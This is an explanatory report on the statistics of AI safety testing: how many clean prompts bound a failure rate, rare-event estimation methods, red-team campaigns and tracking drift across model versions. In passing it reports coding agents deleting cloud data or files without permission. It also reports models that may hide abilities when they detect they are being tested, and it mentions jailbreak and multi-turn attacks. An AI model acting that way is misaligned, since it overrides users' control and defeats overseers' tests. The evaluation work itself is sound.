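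*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. If some deaths did occur, estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

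Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure no more people than human drivers do. A company could drive that far and still have almost no direct evidence about deaths.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles a car has driven. Nobody builds one without many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence a company already had. The objection is fair, but it requires evidence that the precautions justify that confidence, and the same contributor complains that people still claim great levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

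AI developers have a big advantage over car makers because running a prompt is much cheaper and faster than driving a mile. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case and found that if software receives one input a month in real use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, it could meet the aviation target after an average of 16 days of testing. Whether this kind of testing is practical depends on how many tests a developer can run for each real use. A company that gives a model to a few hundred vetted researchers could perhaps run three clean tests for every relevant request. The developer of a public chatbot is unlikely to manage this, because the low cost of running prompts also makes it possible to serve many users.

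Someone also has to check the outputs, and Butler and Finelli note that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. For the 1.1 billion tests in the example above, the grading would have to be automated, which brings back the problem of graders that miss most failures.

### Which harms a benchmark can certify

Kaur uses this arithmetic to draw a boundary between failure rates at which a clean benchmark is worth something and rates at which it is worth very little. The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the model has some elevated failure rate p, or it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of p. A clean test is more likely at the acceptable rate, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how far the result should shift an observer's belief:

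ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

At an elevated failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 prompts comes out clean 59.4% of the time. At half that rate, it comes out clean 77.1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. An observer who thought the two rates equally likely before a clean test should lower the probability of the elevated rate only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

The next table shows how many clean prompts it takes to cut the odds of the elevated rate by a given factor. The right factor for a release decision depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false alarm.

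| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur then supposes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts for one category of harm. If the result has to cut the odds at least in half, a benchmark within this limit can be large enough for failure rates down to about 1 in 72,000. For lower rates, no set of prompts within the limit is enough, however varied the prompts are. Kaur argues that developers should then stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

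The exact boundary depends on these choices. Requiring a factor of 10 would move it to about 1 in 22,000. Comparing the elevated rate with a rate of zero, instead of with half the elevated rate, would halve the number of prompts needed. But neither change would help much when the rate of concern is 1 in a million or lower.

It is harder to say which harms fall on which side of the boundary. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, lies below it, because nobody has good measurements of the rates. Placing a harm requires knowing its failure rate, which is what the test was meant to measure. A developer can avoid this circularity by starting from the rate it needs to rule out, given the model's exposure and the severity of the harm. If that rate is one in a million, the developer knows before testing that 100,000 clean prompts will not be enough.

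The failure rate also depends on what the grader counts as a failure. A stricter grader that flags borderline answers will count more failures, which can raise a category's failure rate above the boundary. The result then bounds the rate of borderline answers, and that bound is useful only if the developer knows how borderline answers relate to dangerous ones.

Kaur acknowledges other weaknesses. The failure rates in the calculations are assumptions, and published estimates for leading models are sparse. The eight test sets also measure different things. For example, XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The mathematics assumes independent trials, but attackers who adapt their prompts may learn more from each attempt than a fixed list of prompts can show. These caveats affect the percentages more than the main conclusion that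 existing benchmarks are adequate for failure rates of 1 in 100 but far too small for 1 in 10,000.

For very rare harms, a single failure is much more informative than a clean result. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 100,000, a clean result changes the odds by about 0.3%, while one failure roughly doubles them. Kaur emphasises that at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure. A model that failed 1% of the time would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is also evidence that the model is safer than that. A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model has a dangerous capability, which no number of refusals could rule out.

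### Prompts built from the same template

All these figures depend on each prompt being an independent piece of evidence. But benchmarks often consist of a few dozen basic requests and variations on them, made for example by changing the chemical named or putting the request into a story. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information than the first.

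Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and the correlation ρ measures how similar the results within a family are. It is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if all the prompts in a family always pass or fail together. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

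Suppose the 520 prompts came from 52 templates with ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If ρ were 1, the prompts would carry only as much information as 52 independent ones, and the ceiling would be 5.6%.

Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the rule of three is only a rough guide. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. In this example, it gives a ceiling of about 0.8%. The two methods correct the simple calculation by different amounts, but both show that it is too optimistic.

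*Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a safety test of 11,167 cases, made up of 3,867 basic prompts and 7,300 variants that rewrite those prompts as attacks. For a model that passed every case, the ceiling on the failure rate would be 0.027% if all the cases were independent, but 0.078% if the variants added no information.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur discusses the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model in 2023, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted only the prompts that produced at least one harmful response. Users see individual responses, and the share of harmful ones could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five responses to each of those four prompts were harmful. For one of the four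 prompts, about half of the responses were harmful.

Repeated sampling is still worth doing because language models answer with some randomness. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that a prompt that looks safe after a few samples may still sometimes fail. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five samples will all be harmless. Repeating one prompt doesn't show how the model behaves on others, which have to be tested separately.

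### From test prompts to real requests

Even 100,000 independent prompts bound the failure rate only on prompts like those in the test. Kaur gives a simple proof that this bound may be uninformative about the deployed model. Suppose a model fails on every request of one kind and on no others. If the test almost never includes such requests but users almost always send them, the test will come out clean and the deployed model will fail nearly every time. For instance, a model might refuse dangerous requests in English but answer them in a language missing from the benchmark. More English prompts would lower the bound without revealing this failure.

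Clean tests therefore put a ceiling on the failure rate in deployment only if the developer can assume something about how real requests compare with test prompts. The simplest assumption is that real requests are no more likely to cause a failure than test prompts are, and then the ceiling of 0.57% also applies in deployment. If the developer can defend only the weaker claim that real requests are at most ten times as likely to cause a failure, the ceiling rises to 5.7%.

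Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is weak evidence about misuse, as Kaur acknowledges. Most people are not trying to make weapons, so a good benchmark of dangerous requests should differ from ordinary use. A comparison with requests from real attackers would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

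If the testers' prompts are harder to resist than anything users will try, the assumption is reasonable and may even be cautious. It fails if attackers find a method the testers missed, or if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers could not predict its reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

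The gap is wider for AI agents, which carry out long tasks and can retry when something goes wrong. Complete successes at a dangerous task are rare, so testers often divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones, where an agent fails all ten test runs at each. The developer wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task in deployment.

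Whether the forty failed runs are enough depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The runs are compatible with a success rate of nearly 9% at every milestone. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. A developer that reports forty failed runs without saying which case applies leaves out most of the information a reader needs.

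Both figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of success at each milestone in deployment must never exceed its chance in the test. The test runs do not check this, and holding on average is not enough. Suppose that in 1% of deployments the agent has a stolen password that makes every step succeed, and that in the rest every step fails. Each step then has a 1% success rate overall. If the steps were independent, an agent with two attempts would complete a two-step task once in 10,000 deployments, but here it does so once in 100.

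## Can anything other than more tests bound a rare failure?

Ruling out a failure that happens once in a million tries takes about three million clean tests, partly because a result recorded only as a pass gives the developer so little information. Researchers have tried to learn more from fewer tests by extrapolating from near misses to unseen failures, or by deliberately searching for failures and then correcting for the search. They also consider attacks that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones much better than a list of prompts does. Each approach replaces some of the tests with an assumption, and checking the assumption is usually harder than running the tests.

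### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request once may not refuse it every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Some refused requests are therefore much more likely than others to get a harmful answer on another try, and testers can measure that likelihood.

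Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the harmful output its elicitation probability. They estimate this for a few hundred test queries, take the ten highest values, and use them to forecast the highest value among many more queries. The forecast relies on a scaling rule:

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, and C and k are constants from a line fitted to the ten highest values. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

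Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will elicit a failure about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A developer who had run 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly have seen no failures.

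The rule comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for a transformed version of the elicitation probabilities. They argue for this choice informally, but the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

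They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers, but it misses answers that give the same information in different words.

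The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from the simpler method were too low 72% of the time.

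A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used sampled answers, is more relevant to a gate. Jones and colleagues looked at cases where no test query got the harmful answer more than half the time, but some later query did. The method predicted this in 75% of the cases. A gate that used these predictions and required that no query get the harmful answer more than half the time would have wrongly passed the other 25%.

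The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six powers of ten, compared with about two for going from 1,000 to 90,000. The sample may also miss the failures that matter most. If one query in 50,000 is of a kind that the model always answers, a sample of 1,000 will include no such query 98% of the time, and the fitted line will be the same as if the problem did not exist.

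More recent work addresses weaknesses in extrapolation. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks for false positives in estimates of a tail's shape. One check is whether the estimate stays stable when researchers move the point where the tail is assumed to begin. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its tail risk are accurate. That could make extrapolation more reliable on tasks like those in training, but the developer would still have to show that real use resembles the training tasks.

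### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

Importance sampling replaces the model with a version that fails more often, then reduces the weight of each failure to compensate. Suppose that a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In 500 tries, there is a 95% chance of never seeing it. A deliberately unsafe version gives the same answer 20% of the time, so 500 tries produce it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as

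0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005

of a failure, because the real model is that much less likely to give the answer. The total is 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05 failures in 500 tries, which is the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. In practice there are countless harmful answers, each with its own weight. Testers can calculate the weights because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might write.

Angell and colleagues built their unsafe versions by adjusting the models' internal activity. They compared importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 samples per request with a direct count from 10,000, and found that importance sampling could match the direct count with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But a direct count of 10,000 would contain only about one failure at that rate, so the comparison is weak evidence that estimates for much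 rarer failures are accurate. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its failure rate by several powers of ten, so a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

The method depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the real model. Suppose the real model also gives a second harmful answer 9 times in 10,000, making its true failure rate 1 in 1,000, but the unsafe version gives that answer only once in a million. In a run of 500 tries, the unsafe version will almost certainly not give the second answer, so the estimate will stay near 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. About one run in 2,000 will include the second answer and estimate a failure rate of 180%. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low.

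Angell and colleagues mix some of the real model's behaviour into the unsafe version, so that the unsafe version can produce anything the real model can. This satisfies the mathematical condition, but an extremely unlikely failure will still be missing from most runs.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied very small models and failures with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They counted an output as a failure when the model's most likely next word fragment was a particular one. For the rarest failures, importance sampling over inputs often returned an estimate of zero. Finding zero failures in ordinary testing still gives a ceiling on the failure rate through the rule of three, but a zero from importance sampling only limits how often the search finds failures, because the search may have missed the inputs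 that cause them.

They also found that a method that tended to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, while a less biased method generally did better when they penalised both errors equally. The first method would suit a gate meant mainly to prevent false passes, but it could still underestimate for the next model.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach rare outputs gradually. Their method starts with a piece of text, cuts it at a random point and lets the model rewrite the rest. It favours rewrites that move towards the rare property, and it repeats this with stronger and stronger preferences. Statistical weights then combine the results into an estimate for the original model. (Combining several overlapping searches in this way is called umbrella sampling.)

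One test of this method used TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. With roughly as much generated text as a direct sample of about 4.2 million stories, the method produced estimates for outputs orders of magnitude rarer than any the direct sample could detect. But doubling the length of the search sometimes changed the estimates for the rarest outputs by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. Some searches also got stuck on repetitive text, such as one syllable over and over.

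Readability suits this method because its score can rise gradually. Many safety failures are closer to yes or no, so the search gets no signal that it is getting closer before it finds one. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother substitute, such as a count of words associated with unsafe answers. The estimate then depends on how well the substitute guides the search to real failures.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

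Multilevel splitting, which engineers usually call subset simulation, also relies on a score. Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, and testers can score how close each conversation comes to it. They run 20,000 conversations and keep the highest-scoring tenth. They then generate variations on these until they have 20,000 conversations above the same cut-off, and again keep the top tenth. After five rounds, the cut-off has reached the failure itself, and the estimated probability is

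1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

This method takes about 100,000 samples. Estimating the same probability directly, with an error of about 10%, would take 10 million. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and adapts the method to AI by learning the score from examples of failures and non-failures.

The first test of SCARCE used a program that recognises handwritten digits and measured how often small random changes to an image make it misread the digit. Direct counts from a million changes per image gave an average failure rate of 0.403%. SCARCE's estimates ranged from 0.402% to 0.403%, while an older version of subset simulation gave 0.96%. SCARCE was very accurate, but a failure rate of about 1 in 250 is not rare, and SCARCE still used about two thirds as many trials as the direct count.

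Their language-model test was less direct. One model attacked Llama 3.1 8B over several turns while a third model judged the answers. The attacks succeeded about 5% to 25% of the time, so the failures were common. Wang and colleagues made them rare by assuming that only a small share of users are attackers, for example one in 1,000, and multiplying that share by the attack success rate. The test therefore shows that SCARCE can recover a common failure diluted with harmless use, but not that it can find something the model itself rarely does.

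SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The other results show that the method's accuracy depends heavily on the score. When Wang and colleagues reused the correction from one style of attack on another, the estimate was about 42% too low. Refitting the correction to labelled examples of the new attacks reduced the error to about 3%, but a developer worried about an unknown attack has no such examples. A score that worked well on the digit images gave an average error of 57% on the language model, and increasing the number of samples from 20,000 to 500,000 did not fix it.

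SCARCE also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it gives a lower bound on the true failure rate, and a release committee needs an upper bound. Under certain assumptions, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being less than 20 times the true rate. If the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 1 in 200,000.

A similar problem is well known in engineering. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) explains that when a structure can fail in several separate ways, the samples can become trapped near one of them and give the wrong probability. For a chatbot, the score might rise steadily as a user wears down its refusals, but not as a conversation gets close to a single phrase that makes the chatbot comply at once. The first round would then throw out most conversations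 close to that phrase, and later rounds might never find it again.

Two newer methods remove some of the practical obstacles. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure, and report better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on both small and large models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to 12 models, two of them frontier models, and estimates how often prompts make them use extreme amounts of computing resources. These estimates apply to a distribution of prompts that the researchers constructed, not to real requests.

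### Attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A developer can also replace a long list of easy tests with a few hard ones. In a red-team campaign, skilled testers try to make a model do something harmful and adapt as they go. Kaur asks how much a failed campaign should reassure anyone, which depends on how often the campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and how often against a safe one.

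Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A safe model is one whose risk is acceptable, so a campaign might still succeed against it by getting an answer that the grader flags but that would be of little use to an attacker. A campaign has a 10% chance of failing if the model is unsafe and a 90% chance if it is safe, so a failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. This is 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. An observer who began with even odds should now think there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe.

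If an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a model multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A fixed benchmark needs about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence, if an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often. But a campaign that would succeed against 90% of both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails, because it is equally likely to fail against either.

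| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Failed campaigns | Odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 3 | 729 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 (no change) |

Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations and did not measure them. The calculation for several campaigns also requires the campaigns to be independent. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial has to start again with different testers or a different random seed, and use nothing from the first. Even this may not be enough, because if the 10% of unsafe models that survive a campaign do so by resisting every method the testers know, three failed campaigns are no more reassuring than one.

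To find out how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous ability. If the campaign can't bring out the ability in the control, its failure to do so in a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it. The control also has to resemble the new model. If the new model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, it might hide an ability that the control reveals. The success rate on the control would then overstate how likely the campaign is to expose the ability in the new model.

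Measuring the success rate brings back the problem of sample size on a smaller scale. If nine out of ten campaigns succeed against the control, the true success rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. With a 10% success rate against safe models, a failed campaign would then cut the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9. The success rate against safe models is even harder to measure, because testers would need models they already know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit where no good estimate exists.

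A failed campaign also provides different evidence from a benchmark. It suggests that skilled testers can't easily make the model cause harm, but it doesn't show whether the model fails once in a million ordinary conversations. Jones and colleagues point out that testers who deliberately search for failures can miss some by looking in the wrong place, and can find others that are too rare to ever come up in practice.

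### Using these methods in a gate

None of these methods can yet justify releasing a model on the grounds that a severe failure is rarer than one in a million. Extrapolation missed a quarter of the dangerous cases in a realistic test, and researchers have checked the sampling methods mainly on small models, mild failures or failures assumed to be rare. The most likely serious error with these methods is missing a kind of failure, which makes the estimate too low and lets an unsafe model pass.

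Importance sampling and forecasts can still give a developer a reason to stop a release. If importance sampling finds harmful answers and estimates their combined rate to be above the limit, the developer has actual examples to inspect, and any missed failures would only make the true rate higher. A forecast above the limit is weaker evidence, but it is a good reason to test more before release. A gate could use these methods to block a release or require more testing, without treating a low estimate as a pass.

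A large developer could check whether the sampling methods work for rarer failures by counting those failures directly. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million answers. At 500 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), that is 50 billion tokens. Dorman and colleagues cite a figure from Google of on the order of 10^15 tokens processed per month, so this would be about two minutes of Google's total. Grading the answers would take more work, and the result would cover only the requests tested. But the published studies of large models lack a direct count at the rates that matter, and this would provide one. Prompts from a small early release could make the requests more realistic.

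Red-team campaigns are probably closest to supporting a release decision, because developers can measure much of the missing evidence. Before release, a developer could require that several independent campaigns fail against the new model after succeeding at a stated rate against a positive control. Meeting this requirement would support a claim that the model resists attackers of similar skill, but it would not put a numerical upper limit on failures in everyday use. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their campaigns succeed against those models.

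## When does a falling failure rate show that a model has become safer?

A developer may be able to show that a new version of a model fails less often than the old one, even if it cannot show that a severe failure is rarer than one in a million. To do so, it has to test both versions the same way and find a drop in the failure rate that is larger than chance would produce. Even then, the new version may cause more total harm if people use it more, or for more dangerous work.

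### How many prompts a comparison takes

Suppose the old version of a model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%. On a set of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the old version will fail about five times on average and the new one between two and three times. Chance typically moves the gap between the counts by nearly three, which is more than the expected gap. About 22% of the time, the new version will do no better than the old one.

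The power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Kaur calculates that AdvBench has 22.6% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and that SafetyBench, the largest of the eight public test sets in the same review, has 59.3%. The usual target is 80%, and the number of prompts each version needs for that is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

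where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.645 limits the chance of announcing an improvement that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, n is 3,679. If the developer also wants to detect a change for the worse, with the same 5% chance of error overall, n is 4,670.

By contrast, 299 prompts without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 1%. Comparing two versions takes more prompts because both fail occasionally and both failure counts are subject to chance. The number needed also grows with the inverse square of the gap between the failure rates, so detecting a fall from 1% to 0.75% takes about 17,000 prompts per version.

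A developer can often use fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones and counting only the prompts where the results differ. In the best case, the new version fixes half of the old one's failures and introduces no new ones. If improvements and setbacks were equally likely, five changes would all be improvements only 1 time in 32. About 1,340 prompts give an 80% chance of seeing at least five improvements in the best case. The reduction is usually smaller because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

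OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a comparison large enough to make chance a very unlikely explanation for the fall in flagged misbehaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and replayed the last turn of each with both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor then flagged misbehaviour and graded its severity. Sol received 73 flags for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Astra received 34. If the flags are independent, the true fall in their rate is probably between 30% and 70%.

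Small tests are also bad at showing that nothing has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says that models "perform comparably" when the difference between them is not statistically significant. If the old model failed one of 50 prompts in a category and the new model failed five, the measured failure rate would rise from 2% to 10%, but the difference would not be significant. Kaplan therefore asks testers who find no change to state how large a change they could have missed (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two separate samples from the same model. Any difference between the samples is noise, so the test shows how large a difference testers should ignore.

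### Changes too small to detect one at a time

If a model gets slightly worse with each update, a developer can detect the decline by adding up the evidence from all the versions, even when no version differs significantly from the one before it. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies methods of this kind to language models, and describes the basic rule as raising an alarm when a running statistic passes a level chosen to limit false alarms.

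In the example below, the developer tests each version on 1,000 prompts. The model has historically failed 1% of the time, and the developer wants to know if the rate rises to 1.5%. After each test, the developer adds the number of failures to a running total and subtracts 12.3, the number of failures that is equally likely at a rate of 1% or 1.5%. If the total falls below zero, the developer resets it to zero.

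| Version | Failures in 1,000 prompts | Failures minus 12.3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −3.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | +1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 13 | +0.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 16 | +3.7 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 15 | +2.7 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 17 | +4.7 | 13.5 |

The developer raises the alarm when the total passes 11.2, a threshold that gives a false alarm no more than once in 100 versions on average if the true rate stays at 1%. The total at version 8 is above this threshold. No two versions in the series differ significantly, including versions 2 and 8, so the developer could have truthfully reported "no significant change" seven times in a row. A simple control chart, which plots each result separately and raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from normal, would also have missed the decline because its upper limit here is about 19 failures.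 To confirm a slow improvement, the developer can run the same calculation in the other direction, adding up how far the failures fall short of what the old rate predicts.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM to monitor companies that run AI models for customers, in case one that was once accurate enough gets worse. The expected delay in detecting a drop in accuracy grows with the inverse square of the drop's size, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect. A developer that releases only a few versions a year could wait well over a year for eight data points. The developer can get more by testing the model repeatedly during training, or by sampling real conversations every week.

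The alarm level also has to suit the model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o mini to detect drift during a long conversation, then applied them unchanged to two other models. One CUSUM rule detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A developer would be wise to repeat the null test after a major model change and recalculate the alarm level from the results.

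### Keeping the test the same

Results collected over time are only useful for tracking safety if they come from the same test, and AI developers change their tests often. In its August and September system cards, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards directly with the new ones. A graph of scores from successive cards would partly show changes in the tests.

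| What changes | How it can distort the trend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The new set is harder or easier | Run the old models on the new prompts, and keep some old prompts |
| Where the prompts come from | Prompts chosen because the old model failed them make the new model look better | Choose prompts without looking at either model's results, or collect them equally from both |
| AI grader | A stricter or more lenient grader moves the scores | Regrade the old models' saved answers |
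| AI agent that runs the test | A more skilled agent provokes more failures | Test the old and new models with both agents |
| Settings | More reasoning time or different instructions change behaviour | Keep the settings fixed, and test more than one |
| Saturation | Scores close to 100% leave no room to improve | Move to a harder test, and run both tests on at least one generation of models |

OpenAI uses the first remedy by running earlier models on the current tests and publishing their scores beside the new model's. These scores may differ from the ones it published at launch, partly because OpenAI tests the latest versions of those earlier models. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. It also suggests measuring how often two versions treat the same request differently, for example when one answers and the other refuses. This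 can reveal a change even if the overall failure rate stays at 1%, because the new version may be failing on different requests.

The source of the test prompts can make a new model look safer than it is relative to an old one. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 5% of attacks, but not the same 5%. If testers keep only the attacks that beat the old model, it will fail on all of them, while the new model will fail on about 5%. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem with its jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. Other AI models wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says lower scores for those models are "expected". The scores show that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but they may exaggerate how much harder it is to attack.

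Anthropic dealt with the same bias by drawing test cases from both Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The test, described in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, restarts real coding sessions just before one of the models did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets of sessions, but how much less depended heavily on whose sessions Anthropic used, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

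An AI judge can change without the developer knowing if another company runs it and updates the model behind it. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendation services, guards against this by recording which judge scored each run and comparing the results with earlier baselines. This will reveal a jump in the scores, but it won't show whether the judge or the product changed. Regrading a fixed set of old answers can show whether the judge changed, because any change in those scores has to come from the judge.

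In Anthropic's automated audit, one AI model investigates another by inventing a situation, playing the user and supplying the results of tools. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was far better at this than earlier models and provoked worrying behaviour more effectively. If Anthropic had replaced the old investigator with Mythos Preview, newly tested models would have looked worse than models tested before the change. Anthropic instead ran about 1,150 scenarios with each investigator, or around 2,300 investigations for every model it compared. The choice of investigator affected the detailed findings but not the overall trends. Mythos Preview was also one of the models tested, and it never scored significantly worse than an earlier model under one investigator and significantly better on the same measure under the other.

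The setting used for a test can hide a real change in the model. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on sets of medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers showed no effect until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer that tested only with reasoning on would have seen a flat trend below 90%, while users who turned it off to save time or money would have got worse answers.

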